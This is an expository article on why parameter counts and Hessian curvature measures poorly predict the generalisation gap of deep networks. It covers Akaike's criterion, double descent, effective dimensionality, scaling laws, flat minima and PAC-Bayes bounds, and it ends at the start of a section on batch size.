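# Why parameter counts and Hessian sharpness fail to predict the generalisation gap in deep networks

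## The generalisation gap and what counts as predicting it

The generalisation gap of a trained model is its average loss on new data minus its average loss on its training data. The gap is usually positive because models usually do worse on new data. For deep neural networks, its size is hard to predict. These networks often have many more adjustable weights than training examples, enough to fit even random labels, yet many of those trained on real data also do well on new examples. Researchers have proposed dozens of measures for predicting the gap. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) evaluated more than 40 of them on over 10,000 networks. The number of weights and the curvature of the training loss are two of the most familiar measures, but neither reliably predicts the gap.

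### Training loss, expected loss and the gap

A neural network for classification is a function that takes an input x (an image, say) and returns a probability for each possible label. Its weights w are the numbers that training adjusts. Write q(y | x, w) for the probability that the network gives to label y. The usual loss on one example is the negative log-likelihood,

ℓ(w; x, y) = −log q(y | x, w),

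where y is the correct label and the logarithm is natural. In classification the same quantity goes by the name of cross-entropy. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 1, the loss is 0. At a probability of 0.5 it is 0.69 and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive.

The training loss is the average over the N training examples, and the expected loss is the average over everything that the source of the data could produce:

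- training loss: L̂(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ)
- expected loss: L(w) = E[ℓ(w; x, y)]
- generalisation gap: L(w) − L̂(w)

Researchers cannot compute the expected loss exactly, so they estimate it with the test loss, which is the average loss on a test set of examples set aside for this purpose. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines and estimates the gap this way.

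The gap tends to be positive because training picks the weights that suit these particular N examples, accidents included. Compared with the best weights for the whole population, the weights that minimise the training loss do at least as well on the sample and no better on the population. Their gap, averaged over possible training sets, therefore cannot be negative, and Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, accordingly call it the "optimistic gap". It can still be negative for a particular training set.

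Terminology for the generalisation gap is inconsistent. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues, 2018) uses "generalization error" for the absolute value of the gap. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses "generalization gap" and mentions "generalization error" and "excess risk" as alternatives. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), the generalisation error is "completely assessed by the test loss". This causes no problem for the fully trained networks that the book studies, but in general the gap and the test loss are different.

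### A small gap and a low test loss

In an invented example, model A has a training loss of 0.50 and an expected loss of 0.52, while model B has a training loss of 0.00 and an expected loss of 0.20. B's gap is 0.20, ten times A's gap of 0.02, but B is much the better model. On new data, B gives the correct label a typical probability (a geometric mean) of 0.82, compared with 0.59 for A. *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks* (2018) opens with the puzzle of how a network can "predict well without generalization", as B does. A quantity that predicts the gap should be higher for B, but one that predicts test loss should be higher for A, so no single quantity can predict both.

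When all the models being compared have the same training loss, the gap and the test loss differ only by a constant, so predicting one amounts to predicting the other. Experimenters often arrange this. Jiang and colleagues trained each network until its cross-entropy reached about 0.01, since otherwise the training loss would have predicted the gap. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, trained to zero training error and pointed out that predicting changes in the gap is then equivalent to predicting changes in the error on new data. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, kept only networks with 100% training accuracy in most of their experiments.

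Outside such designs, readers have to check what a study measured. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) reports its main correlations with test error. Some of its models, large image classifiers with test errors between 21.8% and 37.2%, had not necessarily come close to zero training error. Shoham and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the largest curvature and the generalisation gap are sometimes negatively correlated. In this case the citation holds, because an appendix to the study reports a similar trend for the gap. Many studies have no such appendix, and readers who treat test-error results from those studies as gap results are assuming, usually without checking, that the training losses were equal.

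Studies also differ in whether they measure the gap in error or in loss. Classification error is the fraction of wrong labels and ignores confidence, whereas the negative log-likelihood loss depends on the probability given to the correct label. Suppose two classifiers each mislabel 5% of new images, and on those images the first gives the correct label a probability of 0.4 and the second a probability of 0.001. The mistakes add about 0.05 to the first classifier's loss and about 0.35 to the second's. Jiang and colleagues and Dziugaite and colleagues measured the gap in error. *On the interplay between noise and curvature* (Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues, 2020) and *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) use the gap in negative log-likelihood, which the classical formulas of statistics estimate. Tests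 that use error therefore give only indirect evidence about those formulas.

The conditions for successful prediction may also differ between the generalisation gap and the test error. In *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training*, Johnson and Zhang (2023) trained several networks on the same data and measured how far apart their predicted probabilities were, which they called "inconsistency". Inconsistency followed the gap well on three image datasets, provided that the last steps of training added little randomness. For the same networks, they also checked an earlier finding that the rate at which two networks choose different labels roughly equals the test error. That relation held in some comparisons and failed in others. Because inconsistency and disagreement over labels are different quantities, these results do not cleanly compare the two targets,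 but they are a reason not to assume that a result for one applies to the other.

### Curvature in two dimensions

Sharpness is a matter of how steeply the training loss rises around the solution. A network with only two weights, a and b, is enough to show how one measures it. Suppose that near its minimum the training loss is

L̂(a, b) = 0.10 + ½(5a² + 6ab + 5b²).

This is a bowl with its lowest point at a = b = 0, where the loss is 0.10. The gradient is the list of slopes, one for each weight: (5a + 3b, 3a + 5b). At the bottom of the bowl both slopes are zero. The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives, which give the rate at which the slopes change:

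| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 5 | 3 |
| **b** | 3 | 5 |

The 5s on the diagonal are the curvatures along each weight separately. The 3s appear because changing one weight alters the slope along the other, which makes the axes of the bowl run diagonally. A step of total length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.04 if it increases a and b by equal amounts, but by only 0.01 if it increases one and decreases the other by the same amount. These are the steepest and shallowest directions, and the curvatures along them, 8 and 2, are the eigenvalues of H. A step of length s along a direction with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by ½λs².

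Sharpness can be summarised in a single number by the trace or by the largest eigenvalue. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, 8 + 2 = 10, which also equals the sum of the diagonal entries, 5 + 5. It determines the average rise in loss over random directions, which is 0.025 for a step of length 0.1. The largest eigenvalue, 8, determines the worst-case rise of 0.04. The two measures can rank minima differently. A round bowl with both eigenvalues equal to 6 has a trace of 12 and a largest eigenvalue of 6, so it is sharper than the first bowl by trace but flatter by largest eigenvalue.

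Real networks differ from this picture mainly in scale. One network in the study by Naganuma and colleagues has about 134 million weights, so its Hessian has some 18 million billion entries, too many to write out. Cheng and colleagues estimate the trace and the largest eigenvalue with standard numerical methods that don't need the full matrix. Thomas and colleagues note that most of a deep network's Hessian eigenvalues are close to zero, so the bowl is nearly level in most directions.

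### Kendall's τ

Most studies judge a predictor by the order in which it puts models, and the usual statistic is Kendall's τ. One goes through all pairs of models, counts the pairs that the predictor puts in the right order, subtracts the pairs that it puts in the wrong order, and divides by the number of pairs. Perfect agreement gives 1, a complete reversal gives −1, and an uninformative predictor gives about 0. Here are models A and B again, with two more and an invented predictor score:

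| Model | Training loss | Expected loss | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 3 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 5 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 8 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 9 |

The four models form six pairs. The score ranks every pair correctly by gap except B–C, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. It ranks only B–C and B–D correctly by expected loss, so τ = (2 − 4)/6 = −0.33. The same score therefore predicts the gap fairly well but predicts expected loss worse than chance.

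If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means that the predictor orders 70% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% on average for random guessing.

A measure can also reach a respectable τ for a trivial reason. Jiang and colleagues consider a measure that tracks a network's depth (its number of layers) perfectly but guesses at random between networks of equal depth. It would reach a τ of 0.362 on their models. They therefore also compute τ within small groups of networks that differ in only one setting, such as depth or learning rate, and average the results over all the settings. The depth measure would score only 0.11 on this stricter test.

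Dziugaite and colleagues object that any average can hide complete failures, so they look instead at the setting where a measure does worst. They also discard comparisons in which the two networks' gaps differ by less than the measurement noise. Of 4,000 comparisons between networks that differed only in width, 328 remained, and ranking the other 3,672 would have mostly meant ranking noise.

### Four questions for a predictor

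τ measures whether the scores rank the models correctly, which is the least demanding test of prediction. Multiplying every score in the table by a million does not change τ.

One test of a measure is whether it predicts the size of the gap. Akaike's criterion, a classical estimate that divides the number of weights by the number of training examples, gives a number that can be compared directly with the measured gap. The trace of a Hessian must first be converted using a factor fitted on other networks, and that factor has to hold for the new ones. Dziugaite and colleagues rightly treat ranking and numerical prediction as separate tasks, because a measure can rank networks well and still be useless for predicting the size of their gaps.

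A predictor of the generalisation gap should have the same value for any two sets of weights that compute the same function. In networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero, one can multiply one layer's weights by a positive number and divide the next layer's by the same number without changing any output. The gap therefore stays the same too. If a predictor gives different values for the two sets of weights, at least one of those values must be wrong about the size of the gap.

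How much this invariance matters in practice is less clear. Cheng and colleagues regard it as desirable but do not insist on it. They find that the plain norm of the weights, which lacks it, can still be informative when training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Presumably the penalty keeps training away from the lopsided versions of a network. An invariant measure can also fail to track test error. The path norm, which combines the products of weights along every route from input to output, is invariant. Yet Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, saw it fall from around 100,000 to around 0.1 when they trained the same network on the same images with a different optimiser, while the test error barely changed.

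*Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) defines the task as computing the generalisation gap from only the training data and the network's parameters. Jiang and colleagues likewise rule out any use of a validation set. With new labelled data, one can simply measure the gap. Dziugaite and colleagues grant that such a measurement is tight, but they consider it "essentially silent" as a theory of why networks generalise.

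Novak and colleagues take a middle ground by evaluating their measure at test inputs without looking at the labels, and Johnson and Zhang also use unlabelled data. Thomas and colleagues, however, computed their curvature matrices on test data for their main comparisons. A good result obtained that way supports the formula as an explanation of the gap, but does not show whether anyone could have used it to predict the gap in advance.

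Showing that a quantity is useful in training doesn't answer any of the four questions. Weight decay often improves test performance, but, as Cheng and colleagues argue, a quantity can be worth penalising in a particular training run and still fail to track generalisation across many trained networks.

These questions apply to five predictors: the number of weights, the trace of the Hessian, its largest eigenvalue, input sensitivity and Takeuchi's criterion. Input sensitivity is how much a network's output changes when its input changes slightly. Takeuchi's criterion combines the Hessian with the gradient covariance, a matrix that describes how much the loss gradient varies across examples.

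## Counting parameters

The number of weights is the easiest of the five predictors to compute, because the architecture determines it before training starts. In the early 1970s the statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed that, under certain conditions, a model with d fitted parameters and N training examples has an average gap of about d/N. Akaike's criterion (AIC) adds this estimate to the training loss and selects the model with the smallest total. Textbooks usually multiply the total by 2N, which gives 2d minus twice the log-likelihood without changing the ranking.

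### Where d/N comes from

One parameter is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose a model has to estimate the centre w of a bell curve with variance 1 from N numbers drawn from it. Apart from a constant, the loss on a number y is ½(y − w)². The best fit is the mean of the N numbers, and its squared distance from the true centre is 1/N on average.

On new data, the fitted value's expected loss is higher than the true centre's by half the squared distance between them, which is 1/(2N) on average. On the training data, its loss is lower than the true centre's by the same average amount. The true centre has an average loss of ½ on both, so with 100 numbers the fitted value has an average training loss of 0.495 and an average expected loss of 0.505, a gap of 1/N = 0.01.

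Each of a model's d weights adds to the generalisation gap. Near the best weights, the training loss and the expected loss are both roughly quadratic with the same curvature, so the gap can be calculated one direction at a time. Consider a direction with curvature h in which the loss gradients of individual examples have variance c. With N training examples, the mean squared distance between the fitted and best weights along this direction is c/(Nh²). Multiplying by h/2 shows that fitting lowers the training loss by c/(2Nh) and raises the expected loss by the same amount, relative to the best weights. If the model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its weights reproduces the true probabilities, then c equals h. Both changes are then 1/(2N) whatever the curvature, so the total gap over d directions is d/N. AIC contains no curvature term because of this cancellation.

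The cancellation fails when the model is misspecified. If the numbers in the example had variance 4 but the model assumed variance 1, the gap would be 4/N. Takeuchi's criterion covers such cases by keeping c and h in the formula.

The parameters must also be identifiable, so that different values give different predictions. Replacing w with the sum of a thousand weights leaves the family of bell curves and the gap of 1/N unchanged, but AIC then predicts a gap of 1,000/N. In *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020) give such sums as an easy way to change the parameter count without changing the model's statistical properties. And there must be many examples per parameter, or the fitted weights will be too far from the best ones for the bowl to be a good approximation.

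Deep networks badly violate these last two conditions. Rescaling alone gives every ReLU network infinitely many equivalent sets of weights, and there are often more weights than examples. AIC's number is therefore unlikely to be right for them. But people still apply the looser idea that more weights mean more overfitting where Akaike's conditions fail, and the experiments mostly test this idea.

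### One network, two sets of labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They then trained the same networks again after replacing every label with a random one. Nothing about a random label can carry over to new images, so test accuracy had to be around 10%. The surprise was that the networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. These are the gaps in accuracy, in percentage points, without data augmentation or weight decay:

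| Network | Weights | Gap, true labels | Gap, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 14.3 | 90.2 |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 23.9 | 90.0 |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 47.6 | 89.5 |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 49.5 | 88.7 |

In each row, d and N are the same for both gaps, so any formula that uses only d and N gives the same prediction for two very different gaps. For Inception, d/N is 33, whereas a network that spreads its probability evenly over the ten classes has an expected loss of only 2.3. Zhang and colleagues reported accuracy rather than cross-entropy for these networks, but the accuracy is enough to show that 33 is far too high. With true labels, Inception got 85.75% of the test images right. To reach an average loss of 33, it would have had to give the correct label a typical probability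 below 10⁻⁸⁶ on the images it got wrong.

In the random-label case, the networks miss the true class probabilities because 50,000 examples are far too few to guide more than a million weights towards a solution that gives them, not because the models are misspecified. The true probability of every class is 0.1, and any of these networks outputs that if all its last-layer weights are zero.

Training with entirely random labels is artificial, but Zhang and colleagues also corrupted only a fraction of the labels, and the test error rose steadily with that fraction while the training error stayed at zero. Parameter count also predicts the gap poorly when the labels are true. The fully connected network with three hidden layers has 5% more weights than Inception and more than three times the gap. Across the four networks, ranking by parameter count orders two of the six pairs correctly, a τ of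 −0.33. Four networks are too few to establish a negative relationship, but they show how much the architecture matters at nearly equal counts.

The random-label results are evidence against the idea that training leaves most of the weights unused and so limits a network to a much smaller set of functions than d suggests. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that a simple class of functions would have a small gap on any data. With random labels the test error has to be high, so the training error would have to be high too, but it was close to zero. Explicit penalties don't account for the result either, since Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted random labels with weight decay switched on, though AlexNet did not. The architecture and the training method are the same in both columns of the table, so an effective count that explains the gap must depend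 on the data or on the particular solution.

### Adding weights without widening the gap

*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) varied the parameter count directly by training networks with one hidden layer of different widths on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with each image shrunk to 100 pixels. A network with 32 hidden units, or 3,520 weights, fitted all 50,000 training digits without error. Test error kept falling as the networks got wider, even once they had more weights than training examples. Training error stayed at zero, so the generalisation gap fell too. On the classical view, the extra weights should only have increased overfitting, because they could not improve the fit to the training set.

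Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether the wider networks did better because the narrow ones were too simple for real digits. They trained a network with only four hidden units and changed every label in the dataset to match its predictions, so any network with four or more hidden units could represent the correct answers exactly. Extra width still lowered the test error, even when they made 5% of the labels random.

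Novak and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in 2018. Among 2,160 fully connected networks with 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, the one with the most weights had the smallest gap in accuracy. It had about 10⁴ times as many weights as the smallest network in the search that could fit the data, so AIC would have predicted a gap 10⁴ times as large. Size made overfitting possible, but very few of the large networks overfitted.

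The evidence for the top end of that comparison is thin, because the search favoured small configurations and only a few networks had the maximum width of 65,536 units, all with a depth of two. Novak and colleagues say that smaller experiments in which they ran every configuration gave them no reason to suspect a bias. The argument against AIC holds as long as the gap doesn't grow by anything like a factor of 10,000, even if the largest network isn't the very best. A gap measured in accuracy could not have grown that much.

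### Double descent

These results leave open what happens around the point where a network first becomes large enough to fit its training data. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. Their clearest example is a two-layer network with a fixed, random first layer, in which training adjusts only the output weights. When many settings of these weights fit the data equally well, the method picks the one with the smallest norm. They trained on 10,000 MNIST digits and varied the number of random features. Test error first fell and then rose, as textbooks predict, to a peak at exactly 10,000 features, where the classifier was useless. It then fell again as more features were added, a pattern called "double descent", and dropped below its earlier minimum.

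In two-layer networks with all weights trained, test error peaked when the number of weights equalled the number of examples times the number of classes. For 4,000 digits in ten classes, that is 40,000 weights, or about 50 hidden units. Belkin and colleagues extrapolated that ImageNet, with about a million images in a thousand classes, might need a billion weights for an exact fit. Yet Zhang and colleagues had already trained Inception V3, with roughly 25 million weights, to 95.2% training accuracy on random ImageNet labels. An exact fit requires matching every output, which is harder than ranking the right label first, as accuracy requires, but the rule is still not a general guide to when a network can memorise its data.

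Belkin and colleagues explain this by the range of solutions available. At the peak, essentially one solution fits the training data, and it needs large, finely balanced coefficients. Adding features allows more solutions, including smoother ones. In a small demonstration with ten data points, the fitted coefficients had a norm of about 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000 (after scaling by the square root of the number of features).

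In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in modern architectures. They trained ResNet18s, a family of image networks, at many widths on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels deliberately wrong, for up to 4,000 passes over the data. Test error peaked when the networks were just wide enough to reach zero training error. With clean labels, test error only plateaued on CIFAR-10 but still peaked on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

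Their graphs show test error rather than the gap, but the gap can be inferred. Just before the peak, test error rises while training error falls, so the gap widens. After the peak, training error is practically zero, so the gap shrinks along with the test error. The parameter count therefore correctly predicts a widening gap just before the peak but wrongly predicts one after it.

The parameter count d doesn't determine where the peak in test error is, either. More label noise, data augmentation and more training examples all moved the peak towards larger networks. Nakkiran and colleagues proposed replacing d with the "effective model complexity" of a training procedure, the largest number of examples that it can fit with almost no error. Longer training raises this number without changing d, and in some large networks the test error fell, rose and fell again during a single training run.

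*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that double descent has little practical relevance because it depends on using parameter count as the measure of complexity, early stopping can remove it, and studies of how language models improve with scale generally don't show it. The problem with AIC remains even without the peak, since the error then simply falls as the parameter count rises.

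Adding weights does not always help either. *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* (2022) found that heavy label noise changed the relation between size and generalisation. As the networks became wider, their spectral norm, a measure of how steep the learned function can be, fell with clean labels but rose with 40% label noise.

### Counting only what the data determine

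The obvious repair is to keep AIC's form and count fewer weights. Statisticians had been doing this for regularised linear models long before deep learning, and John Moody and David MacKay applied the idea to neural networks in the early 1990s. Maddox and colleagues revived it in 2020. Their "effective dimensionality" starts from the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the Hessian and a positive constant z:

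N_eff = Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + z).

An eigenvalue much larger than z adds almost 1, and one much smaller than z adds almost 0. With z = 1 and eigenvalues of 99, 9, 1 and 0, the four weights count as 0.99 + 0.90 + 0.50 + 0 = 2.39. The constant marks roughly how much curvature a direction needs before the data, rather than the prior or the weight decay, settle the weights along it. (With z set to the weight decay, the same sum is also known as the soft rank of H.)

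For linear models, Maddox and colleagues proved that N examples can determine at most N directions in weight space, however many weights there are. They illustrated this with a small classifier that had 2,181 weights and 1,000 training points. Moving its weights a distance of about 10 along the 500 flattest directions changed none of the labels it assigned, while a step of 0.1 along the three sharpest directions visibly shifted the boundary between the classes.

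The main test used ResNet18s of varying width on CIFAR-100. Among those with a training loss below 0.1, effective dimensionality had a correlation of 0.94 with the generalisation gap, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. The correlation was 0.91 for convolutional networks of varying width and depth. Wider networks past the peak had more weights but a lower effective dimensionality, which supports the reply. But the logarithm of the path norm did about equally well, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.96, so the result doesn't show that curvature in particular explains the gap.

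A high correlation also doesn't make N_eff/N a substitute for d/N. For the ResNets, Maddox and colleagues computed only the 100 leading eigenvalues, reasoning that the others add little. Each eigenvalue adds at most 1 to N_eff, so the predicted gap is at most 100/50,000, or 0.002. ResNet18s usually mislabel more than a fifth of CIFAR-100's test images. On each mistake the correct label has a probability of at most one half, so the expected loss is at least 0.14. Subtracting a training loss of 0.1 still leaves a gap of 0.04, twenty times the prediction. Maddox and colleagues wanted to rank networks and did not propose this calculation, but it shows that the repaired formula also gets the size of the gap wrong, this time by underestimating it. They also acknowledge that the Hessian changes under rescaling, and compare only networks with the same parameterisation.

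Later work broadly supports using a smaller count but disagrees on how to calculate it. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) reproduced double descent in networks that tell cats from dogs and estimated the effective parameters separately for training and test images. As width increased, the number kept rising on training images but fell on test images once the networks could fit the data. If this pattern is general, a count taken at the training inputs can rise even as generalisation improves.

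*From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2025) uses another definition, the number of random directions in weight space that suffice to learn a task. This number is usually orders of magnitude below d, small enough to give non-trivial generalisation guarantees. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) computes a "Riemannian dimension" that falls as networks become wider or deeper. This dimension is about a thousand times smaller than the VC dimension, a classical capacity measure that grows with the number of weights.

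Not every effective dimension is small. The Fisher-based measure in *Effective dimension of machine learning models* (2021) is of the same order as the parameter count d when the Fisher matrix has full rank and the sample is large. This is appropriate because every parameter contributes to the gap under Akaike's conditions. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) defends effective dimensionality as a source of intuition but grants that it is not itself a bound on the gap.

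### What scaling laws predict

Language models seem to offer a different defence of counting. Their developers do predict loss from the number of weights, and do it well. The best-known formula is the Chinchilla law of 2022, named after a language model from DeepMind. With N now standing for the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

loss = E + A/d^α + B/N^β,

where E is the unpredictability of the text itself and researchers fit the other constants to trained models. But the formula predicts the loss on new text, not the gap. In it, more weights always mean a lower loss, whereas in AIC they mean a larger gap. The two can hold together, as when a bigger model improves on training text even more than on new text.

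Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, split the expected loss into the irreducible error, the remaining training loss and the generalisation gap. When training makes only a few passes over the data, the gap is extremely small compared with the other two. In a single pass, each batch of text is new when the model predicts it, so the training loss is already a loss on unseen text. When the gap is this small, a formula can predict the loss very accurately while giving almost no information about the gap.

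AIC's estimate of the gap, d/N, is not absurd here. Training that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget uses about 20 tokens per weight, so d/N is 0.05, in the same units as the loss per token. The ratio is the same for models of every size, so AIC cannot rank them. Finzi and colleagues argue that the gap must shrink as models grow, because otherwise it would eventually dominate the test loss, which nobody has observed. They also prove an upper bound on the gap per token, one version of which falls predictably with scale. The bound is loose, however. In their worked example it allows a gap of about 1.8 when the training loss is around 2. Since d and N grow together in such training, the result also doesn't show how adding weights affects the gap when the amount of data is fixed.

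That effect is becoming important because computing power is growing faster than the supply of text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes how developers with a fixed amount of text spend the extra computing power on larger models and repeated passes over the text. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews work in which a few passes were nearly as good as fresh text, but the benefit of further repetition dropped off sharply.

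When training data is repeated enough times, larger models can again generalise worse than smaller ones. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse on new text than one with 600 million, even though the researchers had tuned the learning rate and number of passes for each size. They found that the best weight decay was 30 times the usual value, so the harm depended partly on how they trained the models. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also reports that validation loss first falls and then rises as models grow, based on 24,000 runs with diffusion language models.

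*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) fits the Chinchilla law to single-pass runs, predicts the loss that multi-pass runs would reach if every repeated token were new, and treats any loss above that prediction as a penalty for overfitting. The penalty grows superlinearly with the ratio of model size to unique data. Of recent results, this comes closest to vindicating d/N, but the penalty isn't the same as the generalisation gap, because part of it arises from a model learning less from text it has already seen.

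The penalty also grows with the number of repetitions, which AIC does not account for. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) followed one model through 100 passes over the same text. Its loss on new text was lowest at pass 16 and rose from then on, ending well above that of single-pass training. The number of weights and the training text stayed the same, so AIC's estimate of the gap was the same at pass 100 as at pass 16.

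## The case for flat minima

AIC predicts the same gap for every solution a network could reach on a given training set. Curvature depends on the particular solution, so it could in principle distinguish a network that has learned true labels from the same network after it has memorised random ones. Many researchers expect flatter solutions to have smaller gaps.

### Two surfaces slightly apart

The training loss and the expected loss are two surfaces over the same weights, and they differ because the training set is only a sample. Suppose that near a solution they have the same shape but their lowest points are a distance s apart. Training stops at the lowest point of the training loss. If the curvature in the direction of the shift is h, the expected loss there is ½hs² above its minimum, which is small in a wide valley and large in a narrow one. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) include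 a sketch of two such surfaces in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*.

For a small step of a given length from a minimum, the trace of H determines the average increase in loss over random directions, and the largest eigenvalue determines the greatest possible increase. These are the usual measures of sharpness, so there is reason to expect both to predict the generalisation gap.

As in the bell-curve example, the shift accounts for only half of the gap. The other half arises because fitting also lowers the training loss. The two halves are equal on average in the quadratic approximation, so leaving one out does not change how solutions rank.

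The case for flat minima depends on three premises. The training and test loss surfaces must have similar curvature near the solution, which is reasonable with enough data, and training must reach the minimum. The shift between the surfaces must also be about as large at a sharp minimum as at a flat one. Drawing the test curve as the training curve moved sideways by a fixed distance assumes this last premise without justifying it.

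### Fewer bits for the weights

In the mid-1990s, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* for flat minima because their weights can be described in fewer bits. If a small rise in the loss is tolerable, the weights can be rounded coarsely at a flat minimum but need more precision at a sharp one. Each halving of the permitted rounding error adds one bit per weight.

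The minimum description length principle links flat minima to generalisation. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) applied it to neural networks. Under this principle, the best model is the one that needs the fewest bits in total to describe the model and correct its errors. A counting argument shows why this might work. At most 2ᵏ networks can be described in k bits. If the N labels are independent fair coin flips, each of those networks fits all of them with probability 2⁻ᴺ, so the chance that any network does is at most 2ᵏ⁻ᴺ. A network that fits many labels and has a short description has therefore probably captured a real pattern.

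Hochreiter and Schmidhuber turned the idea into a training method. They imagine a box in weight space around each solution, within which the error stays tolerable. If Δᵢ is half the box's length along weight i, the weights take −Σ log Δᵢ bits to describe, apart from a constant. The method minimises the training error plus a multiple of this sum.

The length of each side depends on the curvature. A weight with curvature h that may raise the loss by e has Δ = √(2e/h), so quadrupling the curvature adds one bit. The total number of bits therefore depends on the product of the curvatures, whereas the trace is their sum. A bowl with curvatures of 9 and 1 has the same trace as one with 5 and 5, and a larger maximum curvature, but its weights need about 0.7 fewer bits. The argument therefore favours minima where the product of the curvatures is small, which neither the trace nor the largest eigenvalue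 measures.

It also needs more than flatness. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber add a condition of "equal flatness", which requires that moving any weight to the edge of its box change the outputs by the same amount. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) notes that their longer 1997 paper, *Flat Minima*, likewise held that flatness alone does not ensure a short description. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also assume that every minimum of the training error lies close to weights that complete data would favour, which is similar to assuming a small shift.

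Their first experiment was a two-class problem with 200 noisy training points, on which no method can get below 9.27% error. Ten networks trained in the ordinary way ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that limit, and ten trained for flatness ended at most 0.25 above it. But training for flatness also switched off all but one of the hidden units, so the improvement could have come from the smaller network.

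### Noise and the distance from a prior

PAC-Bayes theory replaces the intuition about short descriptions with a theorem. Before seeing the data, one fixes a prior, which is a probability distribution over weights. After training, one adds random noise to the weights and bounds the expected loss of the noisy network. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, give a version in which the noise on every weight is normal with standard deviation σ, and the prior has the same spread but is centred at zero. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

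E[L(w + noise)] ≤ L̂(w) + expected sharpness + 4√[(‖w‖²/(2σ²) + ln(2N/δ))/N].

The expected sharpness is the average rise in training loss that the noise causes, which is about ½σ²Tr(H) when σ is small. The quantity ‖w‖²/(2σ²) measures how far the trained weights are from the prior.

The distance term can easily outweigh the sharpness term. For 50,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and σ = 0.1, a network with a Hessian trace of 10 and a squared norm of 10 has a sharpness term of 0.05 and a distance term of 0.41. A network with a trace of 5 and a squared norm of 40 is half as sharp, but its sharpness term is 0.025 and its distance term is 0.80, so its bound on the gap is nearly twice as large. Reducing the noise doesn't remove the problem, because it shrinks the sharpness term but increases the distance term. A bound that used sharpness alone would also have a problem, because rescaling can change a network's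 curvature, and therefore the bound, without changing the network's function or its generalisation gap.

Neyshabur and colleagues found that sharpness and norm together predicted generalisation better than sharpness alone. In some comparisons, networks trained on random CIFAR-10 labels were less sharp than networks trained on true ones, but they had larger norms at the same expected sharpness. The researchers also deliberately produced networks that generalised poorly by training them on 10,000 correctly labelled images and a varying number of mislabelled ones. All the networks fitted the 10,000 images perfectly, but those trained with more mislabelled images did worse on new data. Sharpness and norm together tracked this decline well, while sharpness alone did not. The combination fell short on MNIST, where it stopped improving at 128 hidden units although the test error of wider networks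 kept falling.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, optimised a PAC-Bayes bound directly and obtained non-trivial guarantees for noisy networks with millions of weights and only tens of thousands of training examples. Their result supports using noise tolerance together with distance from a prior to bound the generalisation gap, but it does not support predicting the gap from the Hessian.

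### Small and large batches

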